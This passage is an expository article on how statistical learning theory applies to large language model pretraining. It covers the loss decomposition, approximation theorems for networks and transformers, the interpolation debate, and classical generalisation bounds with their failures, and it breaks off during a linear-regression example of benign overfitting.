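# Statistical learning theory and the generalisation of large language models

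## Pretraining as fitting a function from text to probabilities

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers build the models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training then uses chosen examples or reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good output).

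Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of learning from samples. A learner sees some examples, picks a rule that fits them, and applies it to new cases. The theory gives conditions under which the rule will do about as well on the new cases as on the examples. It was developed for small problems, such as sorting inputs into two classes, decades before anyone trained a network on trillions of words. Researchers disagree about how much of a language model's behaviour it explains. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing what function pretraining fits and what quantity training is meant to reduce.

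### The function and how training adjusts it

The input is a prefix, meaning the tokens before the one to be predicted. The output is a list of positive numbers that add up to one, with one number for each token in the model's vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is a convenient round figure, though a modest one today. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) counts 248,077 in Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model computes the output through a long calculation that depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. We write $q_\theta(v \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $v$ after prefix $x$.

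In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) set out this scheme for neural networks. Their function took a fixed number of preceding words as input, and they chose its parameters to make the training text as probable as possible. The objective has hardly changed since then, although the networks have changed a great deal.

During training, the program runs the function over a batch of text and records, at each position, the probability the function gave to the token that came next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss is 0.69 nats for a token given probability 0.5, 4.6 nats for one given 0.01, and zero for one predicted with certainty. The program averages these losses, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average, and moves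 all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats the process with the next batch. People don't need to label the text, because each token serves as the answer to the prefix before it, and a document of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 training examples.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) uses this to show that minimising the summed next-token loss also brings the model's probabilities for entire sequences as close as possible to those of the data, in a sense defined below. The same product rule lets a model generate text by picking a token according to the predicted probabilities, adding it to the prefix and running the function again.

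### Loss, entropy and KL divergence

No model can eliminate all of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three words can follow the prefix "The food was", an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020).

| Next word | True probability | Model's probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
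| expensive | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| bland | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.303 |

The expected loss weights each entry of the last column by how often the word actually occurs: $0.7 \times 0.511 + 0.2 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.829$ nats. Even a perfect model, which gives the true probabilities, would still have an expected loss of $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.802$ nats, because the next word is uncertain. This loss is the entropy of the next word. The difference between the two losses, 0.027 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss the model incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones.

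The general identity takes one line. For true probabilities $p$ and model probabilities $q$, add and subtract $\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$:

$$-\sum_v p(v)\ln q(v) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

The model's parameters appear only in the KL term, so lowering the expected loss means lowering the KL divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. The same holds for text as a whole when we average over prefixes, weighting each by how often it occurs. *A Mathematical Exploration* cautions that no real model reaches this minimum, because optimisation, the amount of data and the range of functions a network can express all set limits.

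In the example, entropy makes up 97% of the loss, but you can't tell that from the loss of 0.829 alone. Developers can measure the loss on real text to several decimal places, but nobody knows the text's entropy, so *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) treats the loss in excess of the entropy as an unknown. Comparing two models is easier because the entropy cancels if they use the same tokens and are evaluated on the same text. The difference between their expected losses is then exactly the difference between their KL divergences.

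### Why nearly every long prefix is new

If prefixes kept repeating, a computer could learn the function by counting: look up every earlier occurrence of a prefix and record what followed. Long prefixes do not repeat. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible prefixes of 1,000 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{1000} \approx 10^{4699}.$$

Training sets, by comparison, contain some $10^{13}$ tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, gives 12.5 trillion; Baptista and colleagues cite about 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, and the Qwen3 models had 36 trillion. At most one 1,000-token prefix ends at each position in a training set, so $10^{13}$ tokens cover at most one in every $10^{4686}$ possible prefixes.

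This count overstates the difficulty, since almost all of those prefixes are gibberish. A fairer count uses entropy. Suppose text held only one nat of real uncertainty per token, about half the loss that *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives as typical of a trained model. There would then be roughly $e^{1000}$, or $10^{434}$, different texts of 1,000 tokens with a reasonable chance of appearing. This is far smaller than the first count, but still large enough that the same conclusion holds.

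*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) measures how often runs of tokens in new text already occur in the Pile, a public training collection of 334 billion tokens. The new text was Reddit posts and scientific papers that people had written after the collection closed. Only 5% of two-token runs were new, but 98% of ten-token runs were, as were 100% of hundred-token runs, to the nearest percent. On average, the longest run ending at a given token that also occurred in the Pile was 4.74 tokens long. Larger collections will contain somewhat longer matches, but the results would not change much. *Infini-gram* (2024), for example, describes an index of five trillion tokens with at least two quadrillion ($2 \times 10^{15}$) distinct runs of all lengths put together.

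Bengio and colleagues illustrated the high dimensionality of language with an example: a full table of probabilities for ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need $10^{50}-1$ free parameters. Language models at the time avoided this problem by ignoring all but the last two words or so of the prefix and counting what followed them. Bengio and colleagues instead gave each word a learned list of numbers, so that words with similar roles could have similar lists, and made the prediction a smooth function of those numbers. Training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom then raises the probability of one about a dog running in a room, even if the second sentence never occurred in training.

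In the restaurant example, one could imagine estimating the true probabilities by collecting thousands of sentences that begin the same way and counting which tokens come next. For a 1,000-token prefix that occurred only once in history, the only observed frequency is 1, for the token that followed. The true probabilities of the alternatives belong to an assumed random process behind the text, and counting documents cannot reveal them directly. Baptista and colleagues offer one of the most concrete definitions of the distribution, tying it to all text available on Earth at a given moment.

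### Risk, empirical risk and the generalisation gap

Training lowers the loss on the training text, but developers want a low loss on new text. In learning theory, the empirical risk is the average loss on the training data, and the risk is the expected loss on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. Developers estimate the risk by keeping some text out of training and measuring the test loss on it.

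The gap can be large because training selects parameters that do well on one sample. In an extreme case, a program could store every training prefix with the token that followed it, and give all 50,000 tokens equal probability after any other prefix. Its training loss would be close to zero, because long prefixes hardly ever recur with a different continuation. On new text, its loss would be $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8 nats per token.

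Finzi and colleagues split the test loss into three parts:

$$\text{test loss} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{approximation gap} + \text{generalisation gap}.$$

The irreducible error is the loss that the true probabilities would incur, which is the entropy of text. The approximation gap is how far the model's training loss lies above that level. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that text has an entropy of 1.7 nats per token and that a model scores 2.00 on its training data and 2.05 on new text. The irreducible error is then 1.7, the approximation gap 0.3 and the generalisation gap 0.05. For the storing program, the three parts are 1.7, −1.7 and 10.8. Its approximation gap is negative because it reproduces even the chance details of its training text, which the true probabilities would not have predicted. The first two parts cancel, so its loss on new text equals its generalisation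 gap. Real language models look much more like the first case. Finzi and colleagues report that when training passes over the data only once or a few times, the generalisation gap tends to be extremely small compared with the other two parts.

Finzi and colleagues note that textbooks often divide the error differently, based on the hypothesis class, which is the set of functions a learner can choose from. One part of the error is the distance between the truth and the best function in the class, and the other is the distance between that best function and the one the learner picked. The version used here has a practical advantage, since anyone with the model and the data can measure both the training loss and the test loss. But its approximation gap combines two possible failures, because the network may be unable to express a better function or training may have failed to find one. *Foundation-Preserving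 Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) separates them by dividing the KL divergence into an optimisation error and the smallest divergence that any function in the class could reach.

All of this assumes that training and test data come from the same source. In the strict form of the assumption, every training and test text is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Pretraining does not quite meet it. The tokens within a document depend on one another, so a trillion tokens are not a trillion independent observations. Developers also filter the data and adjust the balance of prose, code and mathematics after seeing how models perform, which breaks the independence, as Baptista and colleagues point out. The developers of Motif 3 changed the mixture continuously throughout the run, so the distribution moved on a schedule they had designed.

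Duplicates shared between the training and test sets make the generalisation gap look smaller than it is, because the test loss is then partly a training loss. Merrill and colleagues found that 2.4% of the 1,000-token documents they sampled from the Pile's held-out set appeared word for word in its training set, and a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with it. With care, developers can remove duplicates and draw a clean test set, but a small generalisation gap does not show whether the questions people later ask a model come from a similar source.

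### Three readings of "pretraining is function approximation"

People who argue over this phrase often have different claims in mind.

Some people who describe pretraining as fitting a function mean only that the model computes a function and that training adjusts it to data, which is true by construction. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, an essay that uses the long name in place of "deep neural networks", accurately describes these networks as maps from inputs to outputs and the method as curve fitting. In *deep learning is function approximation*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that everybody already knew this. Another objected that the phrase leaves out how the network computes its function, which might involve something like search. Knowing that a chess engine computes a function likewise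 tells one very little about the engine. Whether training fits a curve or finds a program is a separate dispute.

Others mean that estimation from a sample explains why language models succeed. On this view, a model predicts new text well because it predicted a very large sample from the same source well, and because something about the network and its training keeps its loss on new text close to its loss on the sample. This is a causal claim and could be false. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that large models often do well on tasks that seem quite unlike the training objective, even though their greater capacity to fit training data might lead one to expect more memorising and less generalising. A defender of the view has to show that the theory's guarantees are still informative for networks with hundreds of times more parameters than training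 documents, and that a low average loss accounts for the abilities people care about.

The strongest claim is that a language model only interpolates between its training examples. The AI researcher François Chollet made this claim in a remark that Willison (2024) quoted on his weblog. Chollet described the models as a big curve fit and said they "work via memorization and interpolation", which makes them useful for known tasks that match the training data but poor at adapting to new ones. Baptista and colleagues also speak of interpolation, but they mean only that representing tokens as points in space lets a model make predictions for sequences absent from its training data, which few people would dispute. Chollet's claim sets a limit on what the models can do, and testing it requires tasks that are demonstrably missing from the training text and a definition of "between" chosen before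 anyone sees the results.

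## Representing a function of thousands of tokens

Training can only find a function that some setting of the network's parameters computes. For language, the target function takes thousands of tokens as input, and it isn't obvious that a network small enough to build could approximate it even roughly. The usual textbook answer is the universal approximation theorem, from around 1990, which is true but doesn't establish that a network of practical size is enough.

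### The universal approximation theorem

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer takes a weighted sum of the $d$ inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. The output is a weighted sum of the $N$ units:

$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\,\sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k).$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region, and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a network $g$ of this form with $|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon$ at every point $x$ in the region. Cybenko (1989) and Hornik (1991) proved early versions of this result.

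The theorem puts no limit on $N$. Polynomials of unlimited degree have the same guarantee, so the guarantee alone is not a reason to build a language model from a neural network. $N$ can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If the range of each input is divided into ten intervals, one input gives 10 cells, two give 100, and $d$ inputs give $10^d$. If $f$ can take an unrelated value in every cell, the network needs roughly one parameter per cell. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

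Smoothness helps, because the value of a smooth function in one cell limits its values in the neighbouring cells. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989) worked out how much it helps. They considered all functions of $d$ inputs whose derivatives up to order $r$ stay within a fixed bound. Any method that approximates every such function to within $\varepsilon$, with parameters that vary continuously with the target, needs

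$$N \gtrsim \varepsilon^{-d/r}$$

parameters, leaving out a constant factor. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $r = 2$, this gives $10^5$ parameters for 10 inputs and $10^{500}$ for 1,000 inputs. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, report that networks with one hidden layer achieve this rate, so they are as good as any other method for arbitrary smooth functions, and no better.

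The bound describes the worst case in a very large class of functions. Many functions of 1,000 inputs, such as their average, are easy to compute. The bound implies that a real network can succeed only if its target is unusual in some way that reduces the number of parameters needed.

### Why smoothness is not enough for text

Very high smoothness would be one such way. With $r = 100$, the formula gives $10^{10}$ parameters for 1,000 inputs, fewer than many language models have. But text is not even close to smooth in this sense. Tokens are discrete, so there is none halfway between "cat" and "dog". Changing a single word can also reverse the right answer. If a long news report ends "All of the passengers survived, so the number of deaths was", replacing "All" with "None" changes the correct continuation from zero to the number of people on board, even though every other token stays the same.

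One can still apply approximation theorems to text. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, the target is a finite table with one row per prefix. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* extends such a table to a continuous function that matches every entry, then applies a universality theorem. This step is valid, but it works equally well for a table of random numbers, so it does not bound the size of the network needed.

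*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) describes the case where the next token depends on the last $r$ tokens and each document has its own arbitrary next-token probabilities. No method can then improve on the rate of simple counting, which needs a document much longer than $W^r$ tokens for a vocabulary of size $W$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only two tokens of context, the document must be much longer than 2.5 billion tokens.

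Learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that Bengio and colleagues gave to words, restore some smoothness by placing similar words close together. Kong and colleagues start from a model by Mnih and Hinton in which

$$q(w \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\ell(\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_t)) \cdot \phi(w)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ turns a token into its embedding and $\ell$ is a linear map plus a constant. The prefix produces a point in the embedding space, and tokens whose embeddings lie in a similar direction get higher probability. Kong and colleagues replace $\ell$ with two unknown smooth functions, one shared by all documents and one specific to each document. They caution that their version cannot make most tokens nearly impossible, although most tokens are nearly impossible after a given prefix in real text.

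Because the embeddings are learned, training can also separate "all" and "none" in whatever direction matters for the prediction. Embeddings can therefore handle synonyms and opposites, but they do not reduce the number of inputs. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes a list of 1,000 numbers, $d$ is a million, and the bound with $r = 2$ rises to $10^{500{,}000}$.

### Functions built from small steps

The cost collapses when the target is a composition of functions that each take only a few inputs. Poggio and colleagues study targets shaped like a tree, in which inputs combine in pairs, then the results combine in pairs, and so on. With four inputs, such a target has the form

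$$f(x_1,\dots,x_4) = h\big(u(x_1,x_2),\;v(x_3,x_4)\big).$$

A deep network with the same tree shape can approximate $u$, $v$ and $h$ separately. Each has two inputs, so it needs about $\varepsilon^{-2/r}$ units. A tree with $d$ inputs has $d-1$ of these functions, so the whole network needs about $(d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/r}$ units. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $r = 2$ and 1,000 inputs, that is about $10^4$ instead of $10^{500}$. Errors made low in the tree pass upwards, but the steepness of each function is limited, so each level multiplies them by at most a constant. The network can have extra connections, as long as it contains the tree.

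This argument assumes that each step is smooth, but networks can also represent Boolean circuits, which compute with zeros and ones by wiring together AND, OR and NOT gates. Let $\sigma(z) = \max(0,z)$, the common activation function ReLU. Then $\sigma(x+y-1)$ computes AND, $1-x$ computes NOT, and OR follows from the two. A network can therefore copy any circuit gate by gate. It needs extra units to carry values past layers that do not use them, but its size grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit. An efficient program for inputs of a fixed length corresponds to a circuit of moderate size, so a moderately large network can represent the program, provided the network can be as deep as the circuit.

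Parity is a useful test because it is as far from smooth as a function can be. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and flipping any single bit reverses the answer. For 1,024 bits, a table of answers would have $2^{1024} \approx 10^{308}$ rows. But the parity of two bits is

$$\sigma(x+y) - 2\,\sigma(x+y-1),$$

which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible pairs. Combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes 1,023 copies of this formula in ten layers, or 2,046 units. Whether training would find these parameters is another matter, since parity is notoriously hard to learn by gradient descent.

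Parity does not show that depth is necessary, because one hidden layer can compute it cheaply from the number of ones. Other functions do separate deep networks from shallow ones. Telgarsky's proof, which Poggio and colleagues summarise, rests on a construction simple enough to check by hand. The function

$$t(x) = 2\,\sigma(x) - 4\,\sigma(x - \tfrac12)$$

rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the second half. Applying $t$ to its own output gives two such teeth, and every further application doubles the number. Twenty layers of two units each, 40 units in all, produce a zigzag with $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ straight pieces. With a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so the same zigzag needs 1,048,575 units.

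Poggio and colleagues also give the example of a quadratic expression in two variables raised to the power 1,024. A network can represent this polynomial with 39 units in 11 layers or with 2,049 units in one layer. They admit that, for polynomials of this kind, nobody has proved that a smaller shallow network would fail.

It is less certain how far these results apply to text. Text has a promising structure, since sentences are made of phrases and phrases of words, but mathematicians chose the functions in depth-separation proofs to make the gap between deep and shallow networks large. The lower bound implies only that the function behind text must be special. For example, real text might occupy a small, low-dimensional part of the input space, and a network would then need to be accurate only there. Some researchers go further and propose that training is a search for short programs, but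 results about what a network can represent cannot establish this, because it is a claim about which function training produces.

### What transformers can represent

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer updates each token's list of numbers with a weighted combination of the other tokens' lists. A feedforward layer then processes each token separately, with the same parameters at every position. These restrictions cast doubt on whether transformers were universal.

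Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that transformers can approximate, to within any chosen average error, any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain that maps sequences of a fixed length to sequences of the same length. The layers can be very narrow, but the theorem sets no limit on their number. It requires trainable positional encodings, which are numbers added to each token to mark its place. Without them, a transformer of this kind cannot represent a function that depends on word order. For simplicity, Yun and colleagues left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that practical models include.

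In their proof, feedforward layers first round the input to a point on a grid. Attention layers then give every token a value that is unique to the whole sequence, so that "I" in "I am happy" gets a different value from "I" in "I am Bob". More feedforward layers map each value to the required output. The network is in effect a lookup table, and with $T$ tokens, $m$ numbers per token and a grid of width $\delta$, it needs about $T(1/\delta)^{mT}$ layers. For 1,000 tokens with one number each and $\delta = 0.1$, that is $10^{1003}$ layers. Yun and colleagues show that no construction avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

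Later work suggests that universality is less special to transformers than it seemed. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures*, find that an architecture with ordinary feedforward layers is universal if its mixing layers can make tokens from different inputs distinguishable. For a broad family of attention mechanisms, one attention layer followed by enough feedforward layers is sufficient. Because so many designs meet this condition, universality can hardly explain why some of them predict text better than others.

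*Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) studies a different kind of universality, closer to that of a computer that can run any program. With suitable embeddings, one transformer with fixed attention weights can simulate every transformer of a given size on inputs of any length. The resources it needs stay finite as the input grows because the result covers only targets that are already transformers of limited size. The limits on what a transformer of fixed depth can compute in one pass still apply.

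### Whether networks only interpolate

Chollet's claim that language models work by memorisation and interpolation needs a definition of "between" training points. The usual definition uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The hull of three points is a triangle. On this definition, a model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) adopts this definition and predicts that language models will fail catastrophically on tasks whose parameters lie outside the hull.

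Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this definition stops being useful in high dimensions. They cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if it is below. As a rough guide, the threshold is about $10^{13}$ points for 100 dimensions, comparable to the number of tokens in a modern training set, and about $10^{147}$ for 1,000.

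Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out. In a ball of 100 dimensions, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. A new point is therefore almost always further out, in some direction, than every training point, even though it comes from the same source.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained image network's 512-number representation and looked at a few dimensions at a time. For ImageNet, which has a million training images, 90% of test images fell inside the hull in 10 dimensions, 26% in 20, and 1% in 30. Image classifiers do well on these test images, so networks do not only interpolate under the hull definition. The prediction in *The Novelty Horizon H_N* may still be useful for a handful of physical quantities, such as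 voltages, but applied to whole prefixes it would imply failure almost everywhere, including where models succeed.

The hull also depends on the coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the activity of a network's 128 hidden units may lie on a curved surface of only a few dimensions. A point halfway along a curve is between its ends in the ordinary sense but off the straight line joining them, and so outside their hull. He trained a second network to compress the hidden activity of small image classifiers and found that eight numbers, or even four, preserved their accuracy. In those coordinates, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull.

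That finding is weaker than it looks, because with tens of thousands of training points in four dimensions, almost any new point from the same source will fall inside the hull. His test in 16 dimensions was more informative. About half the test images fell inside the hull, but being inside did not reliably predict whether the classifier got an image right. Distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor, which fits Chollet's own idea that networks generalise locally.

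But "local" then refers to a representation that the network had to build, and building it may be most of the difficulty. The parity network ends in a single number, 0 or 1. Any new string of 1,024 bits produces a value that training strings have already produced, so the network only interpolates in that coordinate, even though it computes parity correctly for all $10^{308}$ strings.

Experiments with language models also support this. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes a small model trained on addition and multiplication, with a block of 4,096 problems held out. Accuracy barely fell when the held-out problems were close together as strings of tokens, but it fell by 4 to 6 percentage points when they were close in numerical value. This suggests that the gap in values affected the model more than the gap in strings, though it still generalised across most of that gap. In *Language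 Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), researchers fed six open models embeddings partway between those of two words. In about 20% of cases, the output went further outside the range between the two endpoints than simple interpolation would allow.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) does not use the hull definition. It considers every model in a class that fits the training distribution perfectly, and measures how badly these models can do on sequences up to a distance $\delta$ from anything that distribution can produce. At $\delta = 0$ this uncertainty is zero, and the model is interpolating. A 1,000-token prefix that nobody has written before therefore counts as interpolation if it comes from the same source, although it would almost certainly be extrapolation under the hull definition. The dispute is then about text that the source would not have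 produced, where two models that agree on all ordinary text may still give different answers.

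## Classical generalisation theory and overparameterised networks

A transformer that can represent a good next-token function can also represent many bad ones, such as a table that stores the training text. Classical learning theory guards against bad functions by limiting the hypothesis class. Most of the theory concerns classification, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is an error rate. The experiments that called the theory into question mostly used image classifiers.

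### A guarantee for a finite class

Take a single function $h$, chosen before anyone has looked at the data, and test it on $n$ independent examples. Its empirical risk $\hat R(h)$ is an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, and its risk $R(h)$ is the expected value of that average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart they can be:

$$\Pr\big[R(h) - \hat R(h) \ge t\big] \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

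The inequality doesn't apply directly to a trained function, because the learner picked that function for its low loss on these examples. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads. Similarly, a learner that compares many functions and keeps the best one can pick a function whose loss on the examples is low by chance.

The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. In a class $\mathcal H$ of $|\mathcal H|$ functions, the probability that any function has a gap of $t$ or more is therefore at most $|\mathcal H|\,e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

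$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The learner can now choose any function by any method, because the guarantee already covers all of them.

A model with 1,000 parameters stored in 16 bits each can represent at most $2^{16{,}000}$ functions, so $\ln|\mathcal H|$ is at most 11,090. With a million training examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is 0.074. If the model gets 5% of its training examples wrong, then with 99% confidence it will get at most 12.5% of new examples wrong. Only the logarithm of the number of functions enters the bound, so the gap between training error and the bound depends mainly on the number of parameter bits per training example.

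### VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform convergence

If the parameters can be any real numbers, the class is infinite and the bound above is useless. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class is without counting its functions. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible assignment of two labels to them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

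For a class of VC dimension $V$, Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, give the bound

$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|\hat R(h) - R(h)\big| \le 4\sqrt{\frac{V\ln(n+1)}{n}}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected size of the largest gap in the whole class. For many models, $V$ is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites an exception, the sine curves $\sin\alpha x$, which have one parameter but infinite VC dimension because a wave of high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

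Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise. Give each training input $x_i$ a random label $\sigma_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average the agreement over many random labellings:

$$\text{Rademacher complexity} = \text{average over labellings of}\;\; \max_{h}\; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}.$$

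For functions that output $+1$ or $-1$, the empirical Rademacher complexity is 1 if the class can fit every labelling of the training inputs and close to 0 if it can fit random labels only slightly better than guessing. The bound on the generalisation gap is a constant multiple of this complexity plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. This bound can be tighter than the VC bound because it depends on the actual training inputs.

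All of these guarantees rely on uniform convergence, which means that the empirical risk is, with high probability, close to the risk for every function in the class at once. In two-class problems, a class has this property for every data distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The theory therefore requires no knowledge of the data distribution or the training method. But the worst function in the class determines the bound, even if training would never produce that function.

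For decades, classical generalisation theory supported the advice to use a model class rich enough to capture the pattern but too small to fit the noise. Researchers expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve, falling as models grew and then rising once they began to overfit.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much noise ordinary networks could fit. They used the 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of their networks, a small version of the Inception design, had 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 per training image. It was overparameterised, meaning it had more parameters than training examples.

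The researchers replaced the label of every training image with a random one. With the same training settings, the network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and training took only modestly longer. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When trained on the true labels under the same conditions, it also reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

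This makes the class-based guarantees vacuous, meaning that random guessing would also satisfy them. The VC bound depends on the class and the number of examples, and Rademacher complexity also depends on the images, but neither depends on the labels, so each bound has the same value in both runs. With random labels, the measured generalisation gap was about 0.90, so a valid bound must be at least that large. The same bound therefore allows a 90% error rate on the true labels, although the network's actual error rate was 14%. The finite-class bound is even weaker, since with 16 bits per parameter it only guarantees an error rate below about 1,350%.

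The 85.75% came from a run without the regularisation that the researchers tested, a penalty on large parameters and random cropping of images. Adding both raised it only to 89.05%, so the result does not depend mainly on regularisation confining training to a smaller class. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the experiment also rules out the idea that training can reach only a small part of the class, because the training method itself found the functions that fit the random labels.

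### A further limit on uniform convergence

A more careful repair of the classical bounds would count only the functions that training picks on real labels. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that even these narrower bounds can fail to explain generalisation.

Some newer bounds depend on the size of a network's weights instead of their number. In one experiment, five-layer networks were trained on handwritten digits one example at a time. Test error fell with the training set size $n$ as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

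Their main example is a linear classifier simple enough to work through by hand. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the label $y = \pm1$ and a very large number $D$ of coordinates filled with random noise. After one pass of gradient descent from zero, the classifier's weights on the noise coordinates are the sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label. The sign of the classifier's output is its prediction:

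- On a training example, the signal contributes $4y$ and the noise about $32y$, because the example's own noise is part of the weights. The output is about $36y$, which is correct.
- On a new example, the signal again contributes $4y$. The new noise is almost unrelated to the old, so it contributes close to zero when $D$ is much larger than $n$. The output is about $4y$, also correct.
- On a training example with its noise reversed in sign, the output is about $4y - 32y = -28y$, which is wrong.

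The reversed training set is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires that, on every sample outside one exceptional set of small probability, every function that training might produce has an empirical risk close to its risk. The classifier's risk is close to 0, but its empirical risk on the reversed set is 1. An exceptional set of small probability cannot exclude every such pair of classifier and reversed set, so even the tightest uniform convergence bound is close to 1.

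Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units trained to separate two spheres, one just inside the other, in 1,000 dimensions. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a simple boundary with tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions hardly ever affect new examples, but they ruin a guarantee that must hold for all samples at once. Nagarajan and Kolter caution that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation.

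### Double descent and benign overfitting in linear regression

Linear regression also shows how a model can fit noise exactly and still predict well. Suppose the target is $y = 3x_1 + \text{noise}$, where $x_1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the noise has variance 1. A learner has 100 examples and predicts $y$ with a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The first input is $x_1$, and the rest are irrelevant random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.001. No method can have an expected squared error below 1 on new examples, because the noise is unpredictable.

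With more than 100 inputs, infinitely many choices of weights fit the training data exactly. The learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squares,

$$w = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y,$$

where each row of $X$ holds the inputs of one example. Lafon and Thomas prove that gradient descent started from zero converges to this solution. Each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights, and only one exact fit is a combination of the training inputs.

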